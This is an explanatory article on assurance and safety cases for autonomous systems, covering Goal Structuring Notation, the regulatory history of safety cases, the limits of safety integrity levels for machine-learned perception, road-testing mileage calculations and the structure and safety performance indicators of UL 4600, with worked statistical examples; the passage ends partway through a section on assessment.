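# Assurance cases for autonomous systems: UL 4600, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, the Zenzic framework and their use

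## What an assurance case is and why engineers use one for autonomous systems

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case, and its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, mostly because regulators demanded them. Engineers now also write them for self-driving vehicles, mobile robots and other autonomous machines.

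Several documents set rules or guidance for these newer cases. They include the American standard UL 4600, the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, the British organisation Zenzic's framework for vehicle trials, and United Nations vehicle rules of June 2026.

Authors differ on what counts as autonomous. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) uses the word for systems that adapt their behaviour closely to the situation in a complex environment and rely little or not at all on an operator at critical moments. Such systems also contain software that people can hardly interpret, such as machine-learned software. Driverless taxis and warehouse robots that steer around people both fit this description.

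### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument" which draws on evidence to show that a system will work as intended in a stated use and setting. Such a case has the following parts:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person".
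- An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.
- Evidence is the factual material at the bottom: test results, analyses, design records, inspection reports.
- An assumption, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, put it, is a claim that the author asserts as true without justification.

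A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any single test to confirm or refute. Engineers therefore break it into smaller and smaller sub-claims until a piece of evidence can directly support each one.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the reasoning in an assurance case as inductive, so the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Engineers cannot test every path through software of even moderate size, and they don't know everything about the environment in which a machine will work. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, so assessors can disagree about the same case.

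Real assurance cases are long. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Diagrams are the usual way to help readers find the reasoning in that much prose.

### How Goal Structuring Notation links the parts

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language that researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. It has six core elements and, according to Yu and colleagues, is the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases.

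| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Definitions, scope or other background for a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author leaves unsubstantiated on purpose |
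| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. An arrow with a solid head, called SupportedBy, runs from a goal down to the other goals, strategy or solution that support it. An arrow with a hollow head, called InContextOf, links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed.

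In an example built from the standard's sample elements, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe. The strategy below it is to argue that the designers have eliminated every hazard. A context element points to the list of identified hazards, and an assumption states that the list includes all credible ones. Each hazard has its own goal, supported by a solution such as a fault tree, which traces how component failures could combine to cause hazard H1. If a reviewer finds a credible hazard missing from the list, the assumption is false and the argument under that strategy fails, however good the fault trees are.

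The Safety-Critical Systems Club states that recording an argument in GSN does not make it true. The club expects GSN to improve debate between developers, independent assessors and regulators, because each can point to the step they doubt.

The main alternative to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard. Rushby finds that the two are similar, but that CAE puts more emphasis on the written justification of each step and GSN on the overall structure.

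### From boiler laws to safety cases

Early safety law consisted of specific instructions. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every coal seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Engineering societies later wrote such instructions into codes, and the American boiler code has since grown to more than 16,000 pages. Rushby says this approach has succeeded where people apply it diligently. Its weakness is that the instructions are based on accidents that have already happened.

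Britain changed its approach after a government committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972. Its members argued that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. They also wanted safety measures to be "reasonably practicable", meaning proportionate to the risk and with cost taken into account. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 on these ideas. In the same year, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules that would have required operators of hazardous sites to produce what was essentially a safety case. Before those rules became law, an accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community responded with a directive that required operators to write a "safety report".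 After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry as well.

Other British industries arrived by their own routes, which Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace in a review of six industries:

- **Nuclear power:** the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, with a licensing scheme and a required safety case.
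- **Railways:** regulations of 1994 followed the King's Cross fire, the Clapham derailment and privatisation, which had split one operator into many.
- **Defence:** the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996.

The nuclear industry also produced the structured argument. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design that used computers for emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into a safety case written as a narrative, so they required an explicit argument that the evidence met the goals. For years, authors still wrote that argument as ordinary prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning in them. Work of this kind led to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

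In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance asking makers of infusion pumps to submit assurance cases for approval, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

Civil aviation is an exception. Air traffic services write safety cases, but Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require one, and airliners have an extremely low accident rate. Developers of airborne software instead follow DO-178C, a guideline with 71 objectives for the most critical software. Since 2011 it has mentioned an assurance case as one way to justify an alternative method.

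It is hard to establish how much good safety cases have done. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from that of everything else operators changed after Piper Alpha. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them, and they cite a review of the British major-hazard rules that found no direct evidence of reduced accident risk. Critics can also point to the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, after which an inquiry severely criticized safety case practice. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated.

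### How safety integrity levels prescribe measures

Makers of machinery in Europe mostly work without assurance cases. They follow a sequence from the standard ISO 12100, and the order matters.

1. Design the hazard out. For example, fit a weaker motor so that a moving arm cannot hit anyone hard.
2. Add protective devices against the hazards that remain, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down when someone crosses it.
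3. Tell users about the intended use and the risk that is left, for instance with warning signs.

Where a protective device depends on electronics or software, a further standard applies, typically IEC 61508. Engineers consider each way the function could fail. The light barrier might fail to trigger, or it might trigger when stopping is dangerous. They rate the risk of each failure and use the standard to convert the rating into a safety integrity level (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Tables list the measures that developers should apply at each level during specification, design, coding and testing. Developers can satisfy the same level with different combinations of measures.

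An auditor can check this kind of work quickly, because the measures are either present or absent. The committee that wrote the tables judged that those measures make the product safe, but the file does not include its reasoning.

DO-178C has the same feature. It requires a rationale for any alternative method but gives no explicit rationale for its own methods. A report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how NASA researchers reconstructed the missing argument in the Explicate '78 project. An unstated argument does little harm while new products resemble old ones. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements, though they had traced some to faulty requirements.

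### Why the tables fit learned software badly

Adler and Klaes developed their criticism in ExamAI, a German project on auditing AI, and discussed it with industry experts, accident insurers and standards bodies. They argue that a useful autonomous machine leaves less room for the first step of the ISO 12100 sequence. A robot arm that is always slow and weak is safe, but it does little work. A mobile robot that makes an emergency stop whenever anything comes near is also safe, but it rarely reaches its destination. To be useful, the machine has to slow down only when a person is close, or steer around them, so its safety function must perceive the scene and predict what will happen next.

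Such a function rests on many assumptions about its surroundings, most of them hidden. An evasive manoeuvre, for example, depends on estimates of how fast people walk, which way they will turn and what the sensors cannot see behind a stack of pallets. The tables call for techniques to identify assumptions, but not for evidence that the resulting list is complete.

Engineers also cannot list in advance every scenario a robot might meet in an open work yard with cyclists and many other moving objects. The robot may meet its specification exactly and still hurt someone, because the specification did not account for some kind of object in the yard. Measures against software faults do not prevent this, since the software has no fault. Standards bodies in the car industry wrote a separate document, ISO/PAS 21448, for this problem. The edition that Adler and Klaes examined covered driver assistance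 and noted that higher levels of automation might need additional measures.

One could try to repair the method by adding tables for machine learning, with a row for each technique and a column for each SIL. Adler and Klaes see two obstacles. First, measures for learned software should be as effective as the existing measures for programmed software at the same level, but the standards don't specify how effective those are. Second, the standards set target failure probabilities for each level, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. The standards treat every software fault as systematic and assign it no probability.

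If one uses the targets anyway, the second obstacle is that learned models err too often to meet SIL 4. SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, a demand being an occasion on which the function has to act. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, even after developers have applied many state-of-the-practice measures. That is between 10 and 10,000 times the rate SIL 4 allows.

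This comparison is rough. The figures date from 2022 and depend heavily on the task, and many classification errors are harmless. For example, a robot that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian may still stop. The rest of the system matters too. If two detectors each miss a person once in 1,000 demands and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million, which is better than SIL 4 requires. If the second detector also misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, the joint rate rises to one in 10,000, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Whether two detectors fail together depends on the particular design, so a general table cannot show it. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence and to look for correlated failures in experimental data where they can.

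Adler and Klaes conclude that the developer should argue for the measures chosen in each individual case. They propose a common outline for the argument:

- The developer has avoided learned models as far as reasonably practicable, because conventional software could hardly do the job.
- The surrounding design limits the consequences when a model fails, for example through plausibility checks.
- For each remaining model, the probability of critical failures is as low as reasonably practicable.
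- The probability that remains also meets a stated target.

The last two claims need different evidence. Work on specification, construction and operation can lower the failure probability. Testing measures that probability and needs data that represent real use.

A developer whose model misses the target still has to change the design or restrict its use, because the outline does not remove the classifier's errors. Participants in the ExamAI discussions also said that a checklist takes less reasoning than an assurance case and can be faster and cheaper, and that very few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit an assurance case.

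### Why road testing alone cannot settle the question

The seemingly simpler method of driving a self-driving car and counting deaths would need long tests, because road deaths are rare for the distance driven. The American research organisation RAND examined this method in 2016. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even the 32,719 road deaths of 2013 amount to a very low rate per mile.

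The required distance follows from a short calculation. Let p be the human rate of deaths per mile. If the automated vehicle had exactly this rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For so small a p, this is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate is below p, testers need that probability to be no more than 5%:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

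At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives for RAND's analysis. The human benchmark has since changed. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, and its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

| Human benchmark, United States | Rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
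|---|---|---|
| Deaths, RAND's baseline | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Deaths, first quarter of 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year. It would need more than twelve years to reach the 2025 figure, and one death during that time would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles. The mileage in the injury row is far lower, so road testing can provide some evidence about injuries before launch, but a low injury rate does not by itself establish a low death rate.

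A car with half the human death rate would also probably fail this test, because it would have only about a 22% chance of completing 272 million miles without a death. Testers therefore need much longer distances to demonstrate a modest improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety (2020)* lists estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement and 5 billion from Volvo for a 50% improvement. It also criticises the models behind these estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The zero-death calculation above does not have this problem.

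The RAND calculation also treats every mile as alike, although testers would learn little about city streets in snow from 300 million miles on dry motorways. It assumes that the vehicle stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that much work had since explored the limits of such calculations. Miles with paying passengers add to the total, but only after the decision to deploy. Testing on public roads without some prior assurance also puts other people at risk.

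Simulation avoids that risk but has its own problems. In the second part of their report, Bloomfield and colleagues describe tests of a self-driving golf cart that used the YOLO object detector. In a fully virtual environment, the simulator ran slower than real time and its timing varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. They then put the real cart on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel with a printed picture of a car. In many cases the detector classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, and it classified some nearby equipment as a fridge. It had shown no such trouble detecting vehicles in the virtual tests.

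A developer has to rely on several partial sources of evidence: simulation, laboratory and track tests, a limited number of road miles, and analysis of the design. The argument in an assurance case must explain what each source contributes and why together they are enough for a launch.

### A worked example: detecting workers with an infrared camera

Adler and Klaes illustrate their approach with a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Suppose a manufacturer wants to build a version that uses an infrared camera into a driverless transport system with a fleet of mobile robots. The supplier then has to justify a claim about the component, the manufacturer about the transport system in its intended use, and the operating company about the system on its own site.

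The supplier's top claim is that the information about workers is always correct, provided that certain assumptions hold. Some of these concern other components, such as the assumption that the picture reaching the detection software is not frozen or out of date. The assurance case for the component that delivers the picture can include this as a guarantee, and the manufacturer checks that the assumptions in one case match the guarantees in the other.

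Another assumption, which no component can guarantee, is that the worker has a certain temperature and that the heat-sensing camera can detect it through the worker's clothing. Heavily insulated clothing could hide a person from the camera. The manufacturer therefore states in the intended use that people in the area may wear only certain clothes, and the operating company has to show that its staff follow this restriction.

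Now suppose the operating company issues thick winter jackets. The supplier's test results are still valid, and its claim is still true as worded because it applied only under the clothing assumption. But the manufacturer's claim that the robots stop for people is no longer supported at that site. If the cases state the assumption and link to one another, whoever approves the jackets can find the problem. A certificate stating that the component meets a certain SIL would not reveal it. Engineers can also attach a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to the assumption to check whether it still holds after deployment.

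GSN can represent this arrangement by making each organisation's argument a module. The supplier marks its top claim as public, and the manufacturer repeats it in its own diagram as an "away goal", a goal whose supporting argument is in another module. By drawing the link, the manufacturer also asserts that the supplier's context and assumptions are consistent with its own. If the manufacturer has not yet chosen a supplier, or may later replace the infrared camera with another sensor, it can connect the two modules through a "contract" module and leave the rest of its argument unchanged.

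The method depends on the supplier and the manufacturer understanding the claim the same way. The supplier might take "a worker is in the area" to mean a whole body, while the manufacturer takes it to mean an outstretched arm. In 2015, Rushby doubted that GSN's rules for modules settled such details, and he noted that no software tool checked them. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard developed the modular notation further, but people still have to compare the meanings.

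A supplier may also prefer to protect trade secrets by publishing its claim and assumptions but keeping the argument behind them private. Adler and Klaes see limits to this, because the manufacturer may know of a counter-argument that the supplier has missed but cannot raise it without seeing the supplier's reasoning.

### Which industries rely on assurance cases

Research on assurance cases covers mining, agriculture and manufacturing, but Adler and Klaes found that these industries almost completely neglect the method in practice and in standards. They suggest three conditions that separate these industries from the heavy users: high safety criticality, high system complexity, and a strong need for AI in safety-critical functions. They draw these conditions from *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill.

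Automated driving meets all three conditions. Most German car makers and large suppliers took part in a series of research projects on safety arguments for automated driving, and Adler and Klaes report from their own work with the industry that companies already used assurance cases heavily. Defence and increasingly autonomous aircraft also meet the conditions. The American defence research agency DARPA has funded work on assurance cases for autonomy, and NASA authors have recommended them for certifying autonomous aircraft. A NASA presentation, *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, still called it unclear whether AI-enabled systems have any path to certification.

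The conditions explain less about why the older users adopted safety cases. Nuclear power and railways are critical and complex, but they adopted safety cases long before AI was used in their safety functions, because the law required it after serious accidents. Airliners are at least as critical and complex, and they are still certified without safety cases. Regulators' demands seem to explain past adoption better than the technology does.

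Adler and Klaes offer their explanation only as a possibility, and it may be becoming outdated for machinery. A robot fleet that shares an open yard with cyclists is more dangerous and complex than a fenced-off press, and it needs learned perception to work. The German rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 covers such machines, and the assurance case is one of its key concepts.

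## UL 4600: what the American standard requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other machines that operate without a human driver or supervisor. It requires the developer to write a safety case, and sets rules for what the case must cover and how assessors check it. "We're standardizing the safety case," its main author, Philip Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL 4600 has no tables of measures like those in IEC 61508.

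Compliance with UL 4600 is voluntary. Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), began working on fire and electrical hazards in the nineteenth century, and its 1903 standard for fire doors is still in use. UL is now a group of separate organisations. The non-profit UL Standards & Engagement writes the standards, and UL Solutions sells the testing behind the UL labels on household appliances.

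### How the standard began

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 26 April, Mike Wagner gave a talk about self-driving vehicles at a UL event. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, a company that works on the safety of autonomous systems. After the talk, Deborah Prince, who manages standards projects at UL, began discussing a new standard with him. Koopman, then the company's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical drafting.

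Edge Case Research had a commercial interest in the result. In slides from the company, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) told the mining industry that developers need products to collect the evidence for a safety case. But the company did not control the vote. UL Standards & Engagement (2019) reports in *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600* that by March 2019 a draft existed and UL was assembling a panel to revise it. The 31 experts on the panel when it approved the first edition came from organisations such as Argo AI, Aurora, Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Uber, which had already published its own safety case framework, also had a seat. Other stakeholders, who may propose changes but may not vote, submitted hundreds of comments.

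In *UL 4600*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast from shortly before the third edition, Prince said the standard requires a safety case because companies were using different technologies in different driving conditions. Prince doubted that a committee trying to prescribe what a safe vehicle looks like would have produced a standard even after five years. Prince also said the robotaxi company Waymo was not on the panel.

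### Three editions and no fourth

The panel voted on a draft dated 13 December 2019, which UL allowed to be released publicly for personal use. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) says the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition.

| Edition | Published | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 April 2020 | Used light road vehicles as the main example |
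| Second | 15 March 2022 | Gave the independent assessor a larger role; revised the rules on sensors, object tracking, and getting in and out of the vehicle |
| Third | 17 March 2023 | Added heavy trucks, a more precise definition of one form of safety performance indicator, and clauses on behaviour after a collision |

Trucks were originally going to have their own standard, UL 4600-2. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that panel members then decided trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify one. UL merged the two groups, and UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023) lists the changes that followed.

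There appears to be no fourth edition. In August 2026, the newest date in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* was March 2023, and the American National Standards Institute's web store listed the third edition as the most recent. UL has updated the standard less often than it planned in 2020, when it expected to do so about once a year because the technology was changing so fast.

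### What the safety case has to cover

Chapters 5 to 17 form the core of the standard. Lee and Ihm (2021) describe the first edition's version of these chapters in *Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars*, and the second edition kept the same structure.

| Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|
| 5 | The safety case and its arguments |
| 6 | Risk assessment |
| 7 | Interaction with people and other road users |
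| 8 | Autonomy functions, such as perception and machine learning |
| 9 | Software and system engineering processes |
| 10 | Dependability |
| 11 | Data and networking |
| 12 | Verification, validation and testing |
| 13 | Tools, bought-in components and older components |
| 14 | Lifecycle concerns, including software updates |
| 15 | Maintenance |
| 16 | Metrics and safety performance indicators |
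| 17 | Assessment |

Each chapter consists of numbered clauses. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements, which are more specific points for the developer to address. Koopman describes the whole as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. The questions cover situations such as lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Lee and Ihm give two more examples, a fire in a tunnel and rain in a desert.

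UL 4600 calls the subject of a safety case the "item". The item is often larger than the vehicle, because safety may also depend on infrastructure, services and support processes. According to the scope text of the third edition (UL, 2023), a cloud-based route planner that helps control the vehicle is part of the item. A platoon of trucks can be one item, or each truck can be its own item.

This wide boundary matters because vehicles can fail together when a shared service fails. Koopman and Widen (2024) mention a mass stranding of robotaxis, reportedly caused by an overloaded mobile phone network, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A nearby concert had overloaded the network, although the robotaxis were stranded on a different street. A developer who drew the boundary around the car could leave the network out of the safety case. Under UL 4600, if the car's safety depends on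 the network, the safety case has to explain what happens when the network fails.

The definition of "safe" also applies to the whole item, which is safe if the risk that remains after all safety measures is acceptable, as defined in the safety case. Risk combines the probability of a loss with its severity, and losses include harm to people or animals and damage to property or the environment.

Koopman and Widen write that car makers who follow ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, usually rate each hazard separately and reduce each risk until it is no longer unreasonable. Many small risks can still add up. If a vehicle has 500 hazards and each causes one death per 100 billion miles, each looks negligible, but together they cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly half the American rate of 1.10 for 2025. UL 4600 has a prompt element for adding up the risks in this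 way, 6.1.1.3.a, but it is only highly recommended, so a developer may leave the sum out.

A developer can also exclude difficult conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive, but must support each exclusion with an argument. UL's scope text gives snow as an example. Snow can fall during a trip that began in clear weather, so the developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane. Stopping there is risky, so the developer also needs evidence that snow is rare enough at that location for the added risk to be acceptable. For unpaved roads, the developer argues that the maps exclude them. The argument must also cover a paved road that is still open to traffic after a repair crew has removed its markings overnight.

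The vehicle has to remain acceptably safe in every situation on the lists, but it does not have to provide full service in all of them. Surroundings may be disorderly. One of UL's examples is the first car to arrive at a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows and hay bales in it and nobody directing traffic. The safety case has to cover the field unless the developer has excluded it.

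### The four grades of prompt element

Each prompt element has a grade that sets how much freedom the developer has. Lee and Ihm explain the first edition's grades as follows.

| Grade | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow the text exactly |
| Required | Follow the text exactly, unless the nature of the item makes this impossible; in that case, explain why and adapt it |
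| Highly recommended | Follow the text where possible, with freedom to omit it in some cases |
| Recommended | Preferably follow the text, with no obligation to do so |

The numbered clauses are as binding as mandatory prompt elements. "Pitfall" entries warn of mistakes that developers often make in their arguments, and "conformance" entries explain how to judge whether the safety case meets the requirement.

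Suppose a company builds a delivery robot that carries parcels but no passengers, and a required prompt element concerns how passengers get out safely. The company cannot follow it, so it records that the robot has no seats or doors for people. This explanation would not be enough if the element were mandatory, while the company could ignore the element without comment if it were merely recommended.

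The standard was 281 pages long in its first edition and 291 in its third. On the podcast with Prince, a panel member from the Center for Auto Safety joked that perhaps three people had read the whole document. Koopman also uses the grades to answer complaints about the length. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," he told Mobility Engineering. The developer still has to read every entry to find out what matters.

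Working through all the prompt elements does not prove that the list of hazards is complete. UL's scope text describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and UL expects design teams to add points of their own. Koopman was more confident in material from the simulation software company Ansys, saying the standard is "designed to let you know that you have done enough work on safety". The scope text is the safer guide, because no committee can list everything a vehicle might meet on a public road.

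### One clause from requirement to finding

Clause 8.4.1 in the voting draft of December 2019 concerns perception, the part of the system that detects objects around the vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the clause. The developer must support a claim that perception performs acceptably, and the support must include at least two measurements:

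- The false negative rate shows how often the system misses an object that is there.
- The false positive rate shows how often it reports an object that is not there.

The developer may add "other relevant metrics". The clause does not specify how low either rate must be or how to test it.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles on a hospital campus. Its higher-level claim is that the shuttle avoids pedestrians. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, a set of slides by Koopman (2021), divides such a claim into three parts: the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot steer around them. Clause 8.4.1 bears on the first part. The company has to turn "detects pedestrians" into something measurable, so it claims that the shuttle misses at most one pedestrian per million encounters, where a miss is a failure to detect the person in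 time to brake.

The company must then find evidence for that number. By the same calculation as for road deaths, it would need about 3 million encounters without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence. It could combine labelled recordings, track tests and simulation, but it would have to argue that simulated encounters are realistic enough to count as evidence.

The false positive rate matters because the company could otherwise meet its target by making the detector too sensitive. A detector set to report a person on the slightest evidence will miss almost nobody, but it will also make the vehicle brake for shadows. Koopman's slides mention a shuttle in Ohio that made an emergency stop after a false alarm in 2020, injuring a passenger. The company therefore has to show that the rates of false positives and missed people are both acceptable with the same detector settings.

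Even two good rates can be misleading if the test data differ from the real surroundings. Prince recalled a case that Koopman liked to cite, in which a system had an accuracy of over 90% on its test data but missed everything yellow, the color that road workers in Pennsylvania wear. An average over all pedestrians hides this kind of failure because the people it endangers are a small share of the data. UL 4600 explicitly covers biased training and test data. The company should therefore report results separately for groups such as wheelchair users, children and staff in high-visibility clothing.

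Finally, the assessor compares the safety case with the clause. If the company reported only its miss rate, the case does not conform, because one of the two compulsory measurements is missing. Suppose instead that the company reported both rates but recorded only in daylight, although the shuttle also runs at night. An assessor working to the first edition mainly checked that the case was complete and that each claim could be traced to its evidence. Since the second edition, the assessor must also examine the technical substance, and would have reason to reject the evidence for night driving.

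### Safety performance indicators

A safety case written before launch relies partly on predictions about error rates, traffic and other people's behaviour, and some of these will be wrong. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to keep checking the case with safety performance indicators (SPIs).

The standard defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a measurement, backed by evidence, that is compared with a threshold to check one of the safety case's claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hard-braking events per 1,000 miles. This metric becomes an SPI only when the developer attaches it to a claim, such as "the vehicle rarely brakes hard without a reason", and sets a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, the developer has to treat the claim as false.

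SPIs can cover more than driving. Koopman's examples include how long a vehicle spends too close to the car in front, how often several sensors fail together and how many defects inspectors find during maintenance. For the clothing assumption behind the infrared camera, an SPI could count how often the camera missed a worker whom another sensor detected.

Lagging indicators count past harm, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as how often a backup system activates unexpectedly, give warning before serious harm occurs. A note in chapter 16 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends using leading indicators to estimate the remaining risk, then comparing the estimate with actual harm. For example, if near misses stay constant while injuries rise, the near-miss indicator is measuring the wrong thing.

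### A worked example: three missed pedestrians

Suppose the hospital shuttles are now in service. The claim in the safety case is still that they miss at most one pedestrian per million encounters. After 500,000 encounters, the company has found three misses.

If the true rate were exactly one per million, the company should expect half a miss in 500,000 encounters. For rare and independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. With an expected count of 0.5, the probabilities are:

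- no misses: e^(−0.5) = 0.607
- one miss: 0.5 × 0.607 = 0.303
- two misses: (0.5² / 2) × 0.607 = 0.076

The probabilities of zero, one and two misses add up to 0.986, so the probability of three or more is 1 − 0.986, or about 1.4%. A true rate below one per million would make so many misses even less likely. The observed rate is six per million. Bad luck is possible, but it is more plausible that the claim is false.

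The company should choose its threshold before it sees the data, weighing false alarms against missed detections. The middle column below shows how often each threshold would cause a false alarm when the true rate is one per million. The last column shows how often it would detect a true rate of six per million.

| Threshold in 500,000 encounters | Alarm if the true rate is 1 per million | Alarm if the true rate is 6 per million |
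|---|---|---|
| 1 or more misses | 39% | 95% |
| 2 or more misses | 9% | 80% |
| 3 or more misses | 1.4% | 58% |
| 4 or more misses | 0.2% | 35% |

With a threshold of three, a detector six times worse than claimed would escape notice 42% of the time. As Ratiu and colleagues point out, a claim can be false even when its SPI shows no violation. Waiting for more data would improve the odds of catching the fault, but pedestrians would be at risk in the meantime. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If the company tested 20 separate batches of 500,000 encounters and the true rate was one per million, it would have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

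The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent and that the company finds all of them, but neither is certain. If one patient in a reflective blanket walked past three shuttles, the three misses have a single cause, and such clusters occur more often than the Poisson distribution predicts. The detector does not record the people it misses, so the company has to find them another way, such as by having staff review recordings. If the reviewers notice only half of the misses, the true rate is twice the measured one.

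Once the SPI crosses its threshold, the company cannot simply note the result and continue. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work at Volkswagen companies, set out the response that they derive from the standard. Engineers first look for the root cause. Suppose they find that all three misses happened at dusk on a path under trees. The company can then act on three levels:

- **Operations:** it can slow the shuttles down, close the path to them at dusk or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet out of service.
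- **The system:** it can collect more recordings from dusk, retrain the detector and send out an update. The update needs a safety analysis of its own, including whether the SPIs must change too.
- **The safety case:** it has to correct the claim or the evidence behind it, and it may add an SPI for detection in low light.

The company could change only the safety case, by raising the claimed rate to six per million. That could be legitimate if a second sensor stops the shuttle anyway and the total risk stays acceptable. But the company might be raising the rate only to fit the failure, so the assessor should ask for the new risk calculation.

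The size of the fleet determines how quickly the company must respond. At 100,000 encounters a day and six misses per million, the shuttles miss a pedestrian about every 40 hours. If a software fix takes ten days and the shuttles keep running unchanged, the company should expect six more misses.

Ratiu and colleagues doubt that developers can know in advance whether their SPIs will give enough warning. Safety cases are large, so engineers can attach SPIs to only some of the claims, and a warning may come too late for anyone to act. The researchers propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the SPIs themselves. One would flag every loss in the fleet that was not preceded by a violation of a lower-level SPI. Such flags can help developers improve the SPIs, but someone may already have been hurt by the time the meta-SPI triggers.

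### Self-assessment and independent assessment

Conformance to UL 4600 depends on both a self-assessment and an independent assessment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In the self-assessment, the development team checks its own safety case. The team members know the system best, but they also want it to pass.

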